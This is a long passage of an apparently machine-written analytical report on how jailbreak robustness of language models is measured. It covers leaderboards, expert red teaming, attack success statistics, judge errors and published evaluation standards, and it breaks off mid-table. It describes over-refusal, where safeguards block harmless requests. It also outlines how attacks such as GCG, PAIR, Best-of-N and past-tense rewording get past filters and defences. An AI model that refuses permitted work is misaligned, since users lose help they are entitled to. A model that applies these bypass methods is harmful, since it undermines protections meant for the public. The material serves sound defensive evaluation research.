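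Random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four models, but it can't have missed the same number on each. The expert's combinations produced ten on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. The biology safeguards on Grok 4.5 therefore probably did improve, although the judge's grading may have obscured some attacks that came close.

The human check also provides little evidence about how often the judge misses jailbreaks on the strongest products. It used 200 replies from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and a second review found no real jailbreaks among them that the judge could have missed.

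The leaderboard doesn't measure how often each product refuses harmless requests, because both sets of requests are harmful. A company could score zero partly by blocking many ordinary chemistry requests, and Gleave's question about sake suggests that Fable 5's safeguards do block some harmless ones.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI summarises a model's robustness as the average cost of finding one universal jailbreak by random search. It divided what it spent on each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

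A second estimate imagines an attacker who needs only one. This attacker tries a combination on 8 requests and, if it looks promising, tests it on 103 to be confident that it is reliable. The expected cost is

c × [8 + s(103 − 8)] × N/W × R,

where c is the average price of an attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the first test, N is the number of combinations, and W is the number expected to pass both tests. R corrects for near-duplicates, because ten versions of one idea are harder to find by chance than ten separate ideas.

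If the team finds no universal jailbreak, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, the team sets W to 3 instead, roughly the largest number that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none. This gives a cost of "more than $14,200" for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

| How the team calculated the cost | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
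| Spending divided by jailbreaks found, all domains | $58 | $278 | More than $14,200 |
| Attacker who screens first, by domain | $102–206 | $307–581 | More than $14,200 |
| Attacker who tests every combination in full, by domain | $719–954 | $1,900–6,200 | More than $14,200 |

The ranges exclude biology, where the figure for Grok and Gemini is also "more than $14,200". The models rank the same in every row, but the size of the gap varies. In the first row, Grok is about 245 times cheaper to break than the two strongest models, while in the last it is only 15 to 20 times cheaper. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold gap therefore depends on the method.

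The $14,200 bound is oddly identical for every model and both attackers, even though the formula includes each model's own price and an attacker who screens first should spend less. It seems to be a common cap rather than an estimate for each product. Some attackers could spend less, since a lucky one could succeed on the first try and a skilled one wouldn't search at random. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, so an attacker who started with those would need to try only one or two.

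The dollar figures also exclude the attacker's time and apply only to attackers who already have FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues say the figures show relative difficulty for anyone else, not an actual price.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is less careful. It claims that an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked "across every domain we tested" cost $58. But the technical report shows no universal jailbreak in biology on that model, and $58 is the average cost of finding one that works in at least one domain. The announcement also says that breaking Grok's cyber safeguards cost $24, while the estimate for an attacker who screens first is $206. The $24 figure is presumably another simple average.

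### Why a pass is only a floor

Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a product must withstand any known or easily found combination of the listed techniques in the five domains. Timm and colleagues argue that a failing product lacks defences that other companies have already described and deployed. They don't claim that a passing product is secure.

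The leaderboard excludes all adaptive attacks, which learn from the target's replies. These attacks have to search against the live product, which was impractical for the team across so many combinations and requests. The team accepts that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against the most robust products, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The leaderboard is therefore least informative about the top-performing products.

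Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research on artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, objected in WIRED that the results aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. He added that the company does its own red teaming and uses several layers of protection.

The leaderboard doesn't measure severity. The judge checked whether a reply contained harmful details, but nobody checked whether those details were correct or would help a criminal more than a search engine would. A jailbreak can also make a model's answers worse. Gleave cites one study in which accuracy fell by as much as 92%, and a more recent one from Anthropic in which the loss almost disappeared on newer models. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Frontier Model Forum's draft rating system makes the gain in capability the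 most important part of a jailbreak's score.

But Shah's objection doesn't explain why the same attacks and requests produced no universal jailbreak against Claude or GPT. Developers also disagree about severity. Gleave says that one company dismissed what FAR.AI considered a serious universal jailbreak as "not on our roadmap", while another treated the same kind of output as its highest priority.

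Another reason for caution about the winners' results is that FAR.AI tests models for several developers before release, and OpenAI has already fixed at least one weakness FAR.AI found. A company that has seen FAR.AI's earlier attacks may be better prepared for its leaderboard than for an unfamiliar tester. Most of the techniques are public, so this familiarity probably accounts for little of the gap.

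### What expert testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests safeguards in cooperation with the companies that build them. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies reported that his team at AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tried. He defined these as attacks that a user can rely on throughout a long harmful project with many requests. FAR.AI's definition instead counts separate requests.

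Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the earlier one in about 10 minutes but needed more than seven hours to break the later one.

The roughly 40-fold increase in the time needed to break a model comes from comparing only two models, and the two times measure different things. The team broke the first model with a public attack they already knew, so the 10 minutes is roughly how long it took to try that attack. Davies also called time a rough measure. His team had been collecting attacks for two years, and a newcomer would have needed longer on either model.

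Other comparisons in the talk show how much depends on the request and the company:

- On one model, a jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours, and one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes.
- Among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours.

Davies attributes the progress mainly to deliberate work on safeguards, since more capable models were only slightly more robust in a public competition that AISI helped to run. The leaderboard fits this explanation. Grok 4.5 is newer than Grok 4.3 and did better in biology, but it had at least as many universal jailbreaks in each of the other four domains.

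Experts have also reported attacks on models that yielded no universal jailbreak in FAR.AI's static test.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in the static test | What others reported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | AISI found a universal cyber jailbreak in six hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Researchers found a universal jailbreak that produced help with cyberattacks |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | An alleged narrow cyber jailbreak, after which the US government shut down access days after launch |

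The first row, from Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, is the most informative because it includes the time spent. Six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak, while FAR.AI's 1,500 static combinations produced none. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams attacked different versions, with FAR.AI testing the public product later. OpenAI says that it fixed the problem and that outside red teamers confirmed the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified.

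The other two rows come from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who don't say how long the attacks took or what the attackers knew about the safeguards. The allegation about Fable 5 concerns a narrow jailbreak, which wouldn't contradict the result of a test for universal jailbreaks only. GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearer case because it passed the static test in cyber and still had a universal jailbreak in the same domain.

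FAR.AI's own experts had a similar result with an earlier model, GPT-5, which they tested with OpenAI before its release. They found it better protected against weapons-related misuse than the older o3, but they still bypassed all the safeguards that act during a conversation, as FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. OpenAI was able to address the weakness before the release.

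None of these accounts specifies which documents, scores or special model versions the testers received. Skilled people with time did better than a fixed collection of attacks, but we can't tell how much of their success came from inside knowledge. If companies published the access they gave and the hours testers spent, readers could begin to separate the effects of access and time.

### Thousands of hours of red teaming

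Anthropic deployed its Constitutional Classifiers, guard models that screen inputs and outputs, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Its paper on the classifiers reports thousands of hours of human red teaming.

A total like that can't be compared with AISI's seven hours without a breakdown. If 300 people each spend 10 hours attacking a product, they spend 3,000 hours in total, but nobody has more than 10 hours to learn how its safeguards behave. Three people who spend 1,000 hours each can learn far more, especially if the developer shows them the design. Developers should therefore report how many people took part, how long the most persistent ones worked and what information participants received.

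McKenzie and colleagues make a related criticism of the 2025 trial. They think human red teaming may be a good stand-in for attackers of low to medium sophistication, but that a time-limited exercise could severely overestimate security. They therefore built an attack specifically for layered defences. They tested it on their own small open system rather than on Anthropic's, so the 71% ASR isn't evidence about Claude.

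Davies's team worked with Anthropic on the classifiers. They found several attacks, reported them and helped to fix them. Davies doesn't say how many hours the project took, but his account shows that informed testers could still find weaknesses in the classifiers.

Anthropic described a more efficient version of the classifiers in 2026. Timm and colleagues cite that work when they recommend monitors that read a model's internal states, which they consider harder to evade in many cases than text-only filters. Gleave cautions that one attack may disable several monitors that depend on the same internal states. A test with individual layers removed could measure this.

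### Whether defenders are gaining

Gleave and Davies agree that expert attackers can usually break even the best products, but they draw different conclusions. After a decade of doubting that anyone would solve this problem, Gleave now thinks defenders have the advantage, at least when an attacker needs detailed help over many messages. Such an attacker has to get the model to interpret a harmful request correctly and keep helping for thousands of words without triggering any monitor. He estimates that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's products, whereas FAR.AI has never needed more than a few hours to break an open-weight model.

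Davies thinks a solution is still a long way off, because his team has found more sophisticated attacks each time the defenders improved. The two views are compatible if attacks keep taking more work but never too much for a dedicated group. Having to spend weeks on an attack would stop most people, but it might not stop an organisation that can reuse the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

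The products have also changed since July. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, has published a tracker that includes GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The figures in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* mostly concern problems other than misuse, including prompt injection. On misuse, the article reports only that safeguards against chemical and biological requests weaken under sustained pressure, without naming the models. A buyer of either of these newer models can't rely on the zeros that FAR.AI recorded for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, because a new model or a changed filter needs its own test.

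## Counting successes, budgets and errors

Two teams can run the same attack on the same product and publish very different attack success rates (ASRs). Each team decides what counts as a success, how long the attacker may continue and who grades the replies, and any of these decisions can change the ASR by tens of percentage points.

### Per attempt, per request or best of several

Yang and colleagues, whose audit of prompt injection defences searched through training checkpoints, found one suffix that worked on 75.3% of new prompts. An attacker who plants that suffix in k different documents may need only one of them to work. If the k trials are independent, the chance of at least one success follows the same formula as for a group of independent attackers:

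success@k = 1 − (1 − ASR)^k.

Here 1 − ASR is the chance that one trial fails, and (1 − ASR)ᵏ is the chance that all k trials fail. With an ASR of 75.3% and k = 5, this is 0.247⁵, or about 0.0009, so success@5 is 99.9%.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a request as broken only if all k attempts succeed. By that rule the same suffix would score 0.753⁵, or 24%. The 24% is the relevant figure for an attacker who needs help at every step of a long project, and the 99.9% is relevant for one who needs a single success.

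It is reasonable to assume independence when the k prompts are different and the attacker picks them at random, but not when the attacker keeps trying the same request, because some requests are much easier to break than others. The table shows two invented sets of requests, each with an average success rate of 10% on the first attempt.

| Attempts per request | Share broken if every request has a 10% chance per attempt | Share broken if half have a 20% chance and half have none |
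|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

The formula is right only when every request is equally easy to break. If an evaluator measured a 10% success rate on single attempts and applied the formula to the mixed set, they would predict that 100 attempts break nearly every request, but half the requests would never break.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by giving each request its own chance of success, drawn from a Beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1). The simple formula still holds for a stream of randomly chosen requests with one attempt each. When an attacker repeats one request, the chance of failing every time eventually falls, under this model, only as a power of the number of attempts, because the hardest requests remain.

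Real results may not follow that curve either. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) tested Best-of-N, an attack that sends many randomly altered copies of a request, with about 10,000 attempts. The success rate didn't follow a fixed power law, and the set of 400 requests was too small to show what happens at very large numbers of attempts. An evaluator who wants the success rate at 10,000 attempts should measure it directly rather than extrapolate from 100 attempts.

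Evaluators should also state how they selected each token of the model's replies. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) criticises the common practice of always picking the most likely next token. This makes results easier to repeat, but chat products select tokens partly at random. A model that refuses when tested this way may still comply in some randomly sampled replies.

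### What a zero leaves open

If an attack fails 50 times out of 50, its true success rate could still be several per cent. The usual margin of error, 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), is no help, because it is zero whenever the observed rate p̂ is zero. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For n trials, the ends of the 95% interval are

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

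When p̂ is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²).

| Result | Upper end of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 7.1% |
| 0 of 198 | 1.9% |
| 0 of 381 | 1.0% |

A developer who wants to claim a rate below 1% against a particular attack therefore needs at least 381 trials without a success.

The trials also have to be independent. If ten attempts at each of 50 requests all fail, the evaluator has still sampled only 50 requests. The upper limit for the share of requests that would break within ten attempts is therefore 7.1%, based on 0 of 50, not the 0.8% that 0 of 500 would give.

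Many published tests are too small to rank two similar defences. For 3 successes in 50, the interval runs from 2.1% to 16.2%, which overlaps with the interval for 0 in 50. Beyer and colleagues note that common public datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful requests, and that papers often use as few as 40 or 50 of them. They calculate that even key results from a leading AI company's 2024 paper would have been inconclusive on public datasets alone. In favour of small tests, they note that some attacks need hundreds of thousands of queries per request and that 50 requests are enough to reveal a large effect. For example, a sample of 50 is large enough to distinguish a defence that fails on 0 requests from one that fails on 45.

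The interval covers only sampling error for the attack that the evaluator used, not the possibility that a better attack would succeed more often. In the retest of twelve defences by Nasr and colleagues, PIGuard stopped the fixed prompt injection every time. If that was 0 of 80 scenarios, the upper end of the interval was 4.6%, yet the adaptive search succeeded in 71%. Running the fixed injection on 8,000 scenarios would have made the interval much narrower but would not have revealed this weakness.

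### Counting jailbreaks and missed alarms together

When a detector protects a model, an attack succeeds only if the same prompt both jailbreaks the model and escapes the detector. Evaluators sometimes measure the two rates separately and multiply them. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines an "evasion attack success rate" as ASR × (1 − TPR), where ASR is the attack success rate and TPR is the share of attacks that the detector catches, and calls the result a joint probability.

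The product can be misleading. If 60% of prompts jailbreak the model and 10% escape the detector, the product is 6%. But both percentages fit all three rows of this table of possible outcomes for 100 prompts.

| How the two groups overlap | Jailbreaks and escapes | Jailbreaks but triggers the alarm | Escapes but gets a harmless reply | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 60 | 10 | 30 |
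| As if independent | 6 | 54 | 4 | 36 |
| As much as possible | 10 | 50 | 0 | 40 |

The true joint rate can therefore be anywhere from 0 to 10%. In general, if a is the share of prompts that jailbreak the model and m is the share that escape the detector, the joint rate lies between max(0, a + m − 1) and min(a, m).

How often prompts that escape a detector also get a harmful reply depends on the attack. In the JBShield retest, prompts that lowered only the jailbreak score escaped the detector but never got a harmful reply. With fluent prompts that look innocent to both the model and the detector, the two outcomes could coincide almost every time.

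Multiplying the two rates causes little error when the detector misses nearly everything. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that an attack fitted to the HiddenDetect detector jailbroke Llama-2 81% of the time, and they give a product of 78%. The detector must have missed about 96% of the prompts, so the true rate of getting past both was between 77% and 81%. The error can be much larger with a better detector. The earlier estimate that PAIR would get past both Llama-3-8B and the RTV detector about 13% of the time was also a product, and the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 30%.

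The product of the jailbreak rate and the miss rate is exact if the evaluator measures the miss rate only on prompts that jailbroke the model. A simpler method is to record both outcomes for every attempt and count the attempts that jailbreak the model without triggering the alarm. If one prompt jailbreaks the model but triggers the alarm, and another evades the alarm but gets a harmless answer, neither counts as a success.

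### Equal budgets

Beyer and colleagues recommend comparing attacks either by success rate at the same budget or by budget at the same success rate. The result of either comparison depends on how the evaluator measures the budget. In their figures, the ranking of GCG and PAIR reverses when the measure changes.

| Cost of attacking one request at default settings | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes (single runs of a model), leaving out the judge | About 256,000 | Up to 60,000 |
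| Prompts sent to the company's service, if the attacker has a copy of the model | 1 | Up to 60 |

GCG uses about four times as much computation as PAIR, and more once its 500 gradient calculations are included. But it sends far fewer messages that the company could notice, because the attacker can run the whole search privately on a copy of the target and send only the finished prompt. An attacker using PAIR has to keep querying the target itself unless they also have a copy.

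*AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for jailbreak tests, records queries, elapsed time and computation. It also separates the resources used to find a prompt from those used to sample replies to it. GCG uses most of its budget to find the prompt, while Best-of-N uses most of its budget to sample replies. A company that bans accounts for sending hundreds of similar prompts could stop Best-of-N but might never notice GCG.

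The most informative way to report a result is a curve that plots the share of requests broken so far against the budget. In a hypothetical comparison, attack A breaks 30% of requests within 10 queries and 40% within 1,000, while attack B breaks 5% and then 80%. An evaluator would call A the stronger attack if the test stopped at 10 queries, but B if it stopped at 1,000. The curve also shows whether the share of broken requests was still rising when the test ended.

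The axis can show computation or working hours instead of queries, and hours make most sense for human testers. A single average, such as FAR.AI's dollars per universal jailbreak, doesn't show the shape of the curve. Averages can also leave out failures. An average of twenty queries per success can make an attack look alarming even if it broke only 5 of 100 requests. Each of the other 95 would take more queries than the whole budget allowed, and how many more is unknown. Those 95 belong in the denominator at every point on the curve.

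The gap between the curves with and without a defence shows how much the defence adds at each budget.

### How judges inflate success rates

A larger budget gives the attacker more chances to succeed and the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, independently each time, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 harmless replies is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. An attack that makes 100 attempts at each request could then have a reported ASR of 63% without any real jailbreak. Beyer and colleagues want evaluators to allow for these errors whenever they grade many replies per request, and to check the successes by hand.

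*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) measured how badly judges can fail under attack. The researchers ran five jailbreak attacks on four open models, using 100 requests from HarmBench. One automatic judge screened the replies, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper's text swaps this figure with the 78% for harmless replies.)

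The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, half of which were harmful according to the human ratings. The judges did little better than guessing. HarmBench's own judge was right as little as 45% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B's replies to unaltered requests. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

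These errors changed which attack looked strongest. When the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision (the share of flagged replies that people also rated harmful), Best-of-N fell from the most successful attack to the least successful in their main example.

The comparison with a coin flip applies only to replies that one judge had already flagged, because people rated no others. The sample therefore left out the many plain refusals that almost any judge would get right, and the same four judges would presumably be much more accurate across all the replies in a typical test. The study also doesn't measure how many real jailbreaks the first judge missed, so the correction removes false successes without adding missed ones. Some judges err mainly by missing real jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's did.

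Multiplying by precision is also too crude when the judge has flagged several replies to one request, since only one of them has to be a real jailbreak. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request, instead of stopping at the first, to make it more likely that at least one is real.

A judge can miscount successes for a reason as simple as punctuation. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, scored the same 250 replies from Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. A simple rule, which counted any reply as a success unless it was very short or contained a stock refusal phrase, gave an ASR of 40.8%. An LLM judge gave 18.4%. At least 49 of the rule's 102 successes were refusals that it missed because they used curly apostrophes, which its list of phrases didn't include.

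The definition of success mattered even more. Across the seven models in that study, attacks that disguised the text of a request succeeded 62.3% of the time if partly harmful replies counted, and 7.1% if they didn't. Niloy and Rahaman hadn't yet checked either judge against human labels, so none of these rates is reliable, but they do show how much the success rate for the same replies can change with the definition.

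A judge's errors can also make one defence look better than another. Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million replies and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. They cite evidence that judges wrongly flag more replies from models trained with Circuit Breakers than from ordinary ones. They suggest that people check about 100 replies for each new attack or defence. The sample should include both replies that the judge flagged and replies that it passed, because each group reveals only one kind of error.

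The judge also has to be different from the defence. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that a system could use the judge as its output filter. It would then block everything the judge might count as a successful attack and score perfectly, however many harmful replies the judge misses. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* did this deliberately with a benchmark for toxic text. Filtering replies with the benchmark's own scoring tool reduced the measured toxicity of all five models from as high as 92.1% to zero.

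### Faults and choices in the test software

The code that runs an attack can change the result as much as the judge does. *AdversariaLLM* corrected several faults in how existing tools handle tokens and got an ASR up to 28% higher on some models, with the same weights, requests and attack algorithm. The faults had made those models look more robust than they were. The paper doesn't specify whether the increase is in percentage points or relative to the original ASR, so a 28% increase from 50% could mean 78% or 64%.

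One such fault is in the spacing of the target reply. Spaces and control tokens normally appear in particular places in a model's text, and if the target reply doesn't match this format, GCG has to force the model to produce an unnatural sequence.

Other faults make an attack look too strong. GCG searches over tokens, but a user can send only text. When software splits that text into tokens, it may merge the end of the request with the start of the suffix. The search can therefore report as a success a token sequence that nobody could produce by typing. In 3,000 GCG runs, the toolbox's stricter check rejected 2% more candidates than existing tools did, and this affected 94% of the runs.

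The ASR also varies between set-ups that a careful researcher might use. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B with several of them. With a system message, the ASR ranged from 71%, when they stored the model's weights at lower precision, to 85%, when they used a popular library's default chat template. Without the system message, it was 47%. A ten-point gap between two papers could therefore come entirely from the set-up, so evaluators should publish theirs in full and keep it the same for every defence they compare.

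### Harm and the word "purple"

Better judges can't remove all the uncertainty, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some places. HarmBench tests whether models reproduce copyrighted text, which some developers never trained their models to refuse. Rando and colleagues add that a non-expert can't easily tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

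In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues propose that some research use targets that a computer can verify exactly. For example, a test could check whether a reply contains a slur. It could also use a model trained to reveal a key only when the prompt contains a hidden trigger. With such a model, the evaluator would know that a working attack exists, so a failed search would show a weakness in the attack rather than strength in the model.

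The Purple Problem is an example of this approach. It counts a reply as unsafe only if it contains the word "purple". Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan trained three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, to avoid the word, then tested them on 285 questions that invite it. None of the models said it under ordinary questioning. The table shows how often they said it after the researchers added further defences. Its figures are converted from the paper's defence success rates.

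| Added defence | ASR with GCG suffixes made without regard to it | ASR with an attack fitted to it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of GCG suffixes | 0% | 91.3–100% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 0–0.4% | 62.5–89.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 0% | 75.8–100% |

Adapting the attack to each defence took little effort. The researchers reran GCG on the model that had received the added training. They told the paraphraser to copy the suffix unchanged. To evade the filter, they put enough ordinary text before the suffix to make the whole prompt look probable.

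A vague definition or a bad judge cannot explain these failures, because a simple text search can check whether a reply contains the word "purple". The defences' failure to enforce such a simple rule is a bad sign for their ability to enforce a rule about harm. A good score on the Purple Problem, however, is weak evidence of protection against jailbreaks, because a filter that searches each reply for the word would solve the problem completely, and developers have no such filter for harm.

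Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection, that simple targets can draw attention away from real systems, which combine filters, models and account monitoring. They also mention that people could jailbreak many leading models just by putting a harmful request in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks hadn't revealed. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers should declare in their papers whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. That division seems sensible, because an exact target is better for comparing search algorithms or finding out why a defence fails, while a claim about a product needs harmful requests and human checks, even though the resulting ASR is less precise.

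### False refusals and usefulness

Evaluations should always report a false refusal rate alongside ASR, because a system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan tried HarmBench's classifier as an output filter on ordinary reading-comprehension questions. It blocked 64.3% of the answers, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%.

Measuring false refusals takes little compute, since each harmless prompt needs only one reply and no search. But Beyer and colleagues found that few papers on defences report the trade-off properly, and some samples are very small. Niloy and Rahaman tested three of their four defences on ten harmless prompts. By the Wilson formula, even 0 refusals in 10 would be consistent with a true rate of up to 28%. They didn't measure false refusals for the fourth defence, a reminder to refuse harmful requests, which had reduced the ASR the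 most.

The harmless prompts should include ordinary requests and requests that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about stabbing a balloon, but not borderline cases. One public dataset includes a request for a realistic phishing email, supposedly to learn the warning signs, among its harmless prompts, but a developer might reasonably want the model to refuse it.

A stricter threshold usually lowers a guard's ASR and raises its false refusal rate, so comparing two guards at their default settings is unfair. An evaluator can instead set both to flag the same share of harmless prompts and compare their ASRs. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues set the detectors they attacked to flag 5% of ordinary prompts. That rate may be acceptable in an experiment, but a service with a million harmless requests a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them.

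A defence can also make answers worse without causing refusals, so the evaluator should compare performance on ordinary tasks with and without it. All of these measurements should use the same configuration. *AdversariaLLM* points out that a model may be robust but overcautious with one system message, and less robust but less overcautious with another. A developer who measured robustness with the first message and usefulness with the second would report a combination that neither configuration provides.

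## Published standards, and how to judge a robustness claim

Two evaluators who count successes the same way can still test against very different attackers. Since 2019, researchers, a government institute and industry groups have proposed rules for testing defences and reporting the results. Most of these rules are voluntary, and some are for measuring something other than robustness.

### The 2019 checklist and its successor

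Published standards for judging robustness claims began with a checklist that Carlini and colleagues wrote for people who defend image classifiers. It sorts mistakes by severity. The severe ones, which can invalidate any claim of robustness, include having no precise threat model, assuming that the attacker doesn't know how the defence works, and attacking only part of the defence. Less serious mistakes include stopping the attack's search too early, which an evaluator can check for by doubling the number of steps and seeing whether the success rate rises.

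The first item on the list is a warning not to follow the list mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues say that a useless defence could satisfy every item, and that some of the strongest defences known in 2019 did not satisfy them all. They included each item because it would have exposed several flawed evaluations they knew of. A reviewer can therefore use the checklist to find faults, but not to certify a defence. The checklist also predates LLM judges and multi-turn attacks, and Carlini and colleagues expected the common mistakes to change.

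The published standards also apply to attackers, who must stay within the threat model that the defence's designers stated. Suppose a developer claims only that a filter stops single-turn jailbreaks. Someone who gets past it in a ten-turn conversation has found something customers should know about, but hasn't refuted the claim.

Nasr and colleagues updated the advice for LLMs in 2025, mainly by adding human attackers. They want companies to keep using human red teamers and to give them the details of every defence in the system. They want academics to spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand, because the people who design a defence often know best where it is weak. They also want academics to release their code and give other people an easy way to send prompts to the defended model.

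Their own competition didn't follow the first of these recommendations, because its participants were uninformed attackers. If they had failed, that would have been weak evidence that informed attackers would fail too.

Nasr and colleagues also warn designers against treating the published attacks as a target. A designer could adjust a defence until one search fails to break it, and another search could still succeed. They write that an evaluation can at most "*fail to prove that the defense is broken*".

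### Rules for deployed safeguards

Both papers mainly address researchers who test a defence they have published. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, addresses companies that run a product. It recommends five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop, and what the company assumes about those attackers.
2. Describe the safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep attackers from using it at all, and some keep the others effective over time.
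3. Gather evidence, such as red teaming of the whole system or single components, static tests and automated attacks. Third parties should either collect some of this evidence or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Write a justification for why the evidence and the plan are enough, show it to relevant third parties, and consider publishing it with sensitive details removed.

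The first step is to restate a usage policy as a requirement that can be tested. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks", and the safeguards fail this requirement if a tester manages to carry out a cyberattack.

However, AISI leaves the choice of attacker to the company and counts static tests as one kind of evidence. Readers therefore can't tell from a company's claim to have followed AISI's principles whether anyone attacked the safeguards with knowledge of how they work. They should be able to find that in the published justification. In May 2025, AISI followed up with *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

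A narrower proposal, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, comes from a research organisation that studies AI governance. It makes seven recommendations to developers:

- Report results on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk, with the share of harmless prompts blocked.
- Report in a standard way how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they have.
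- Assess each major version of the product separately, because one model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers.
- Specify how the safeguards must improve as the model becomes more useful for biological misuse.
- Report how new findings lead to reassessments and changes.
- Set up trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more scientifically capable.
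- Add other oversight wherever those researchers get looser restrictions.

The first recommendation would make products such as Claude Fable 5 easier to judge. Anthropic says it set that model's cyber classifiers to block a wider margin of harmless requests than it had for earlier models. A low ASR on cyber requests partly reflects that choice, so a buyer also needs to see how often the model refuses harmless requests. The second recommendation fills a gap in most jailbreak tests, which count a reply as harmful without checking whether the jailbroken model still gives competent help.

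GovAI concedes that current evaluations mostly test model-level safeguards and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. It proposes combining everything into "safeguard levels", each adequate against certain kinds of attacker, but has only sketched this idea so far.

### Covering the range of attacks

Evaluators who use different collections of jailbreaks can't easily compare their results. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by classifying attacks before testing any model. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published the paper.

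According to MLCommons, the classification sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model, with each attack in exactly one category. Evaluators build several variants for each category and run every request with and without the attack. They also check the judge's accuracy separately for each family of attacks, because a judge can be accurate on average and still be wrong nearly every time on one family.

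Classifying attacks would show when one technique dominates a static test, which is a common problem. If 900 of 1,000 prompts use role-play, for example, the overall ASR mostly measures how well role-play works. But the rule of one category per attack may be awkward to apply to attacks that combine several techniques, such as FAR.AI's.

MLCommons describes the 2026 work as groundwork rather than a benchmark. It covers only single prompts from an attacker with black-box access, so even a complete version would not measure robustness to attackers who learn from refusals.

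An earlier MLCommons benchmark reports a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety score in ordinary use and its score under attack. MLCommons found that none of the 39 models it covered did as well under attack as in ordinary use. Ranking models by this gap can be misleading. Suppose model A gives safe replies 95% of the time in ordinary use and 75% under attack, while model B gives them 60% and 55% of the time. B has the smaller gap, 5 points against 20, but is less safe in both conditions.

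### Rating a jailbreak that someone has already found

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, released a Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. According to Kumari in *Explained*, the framework covers successful attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. It has four scores, each from 0 to 3, and Tom's Hardware describes the two ends of each scale.

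| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model is about as capable in cyberattacks as one with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target only | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
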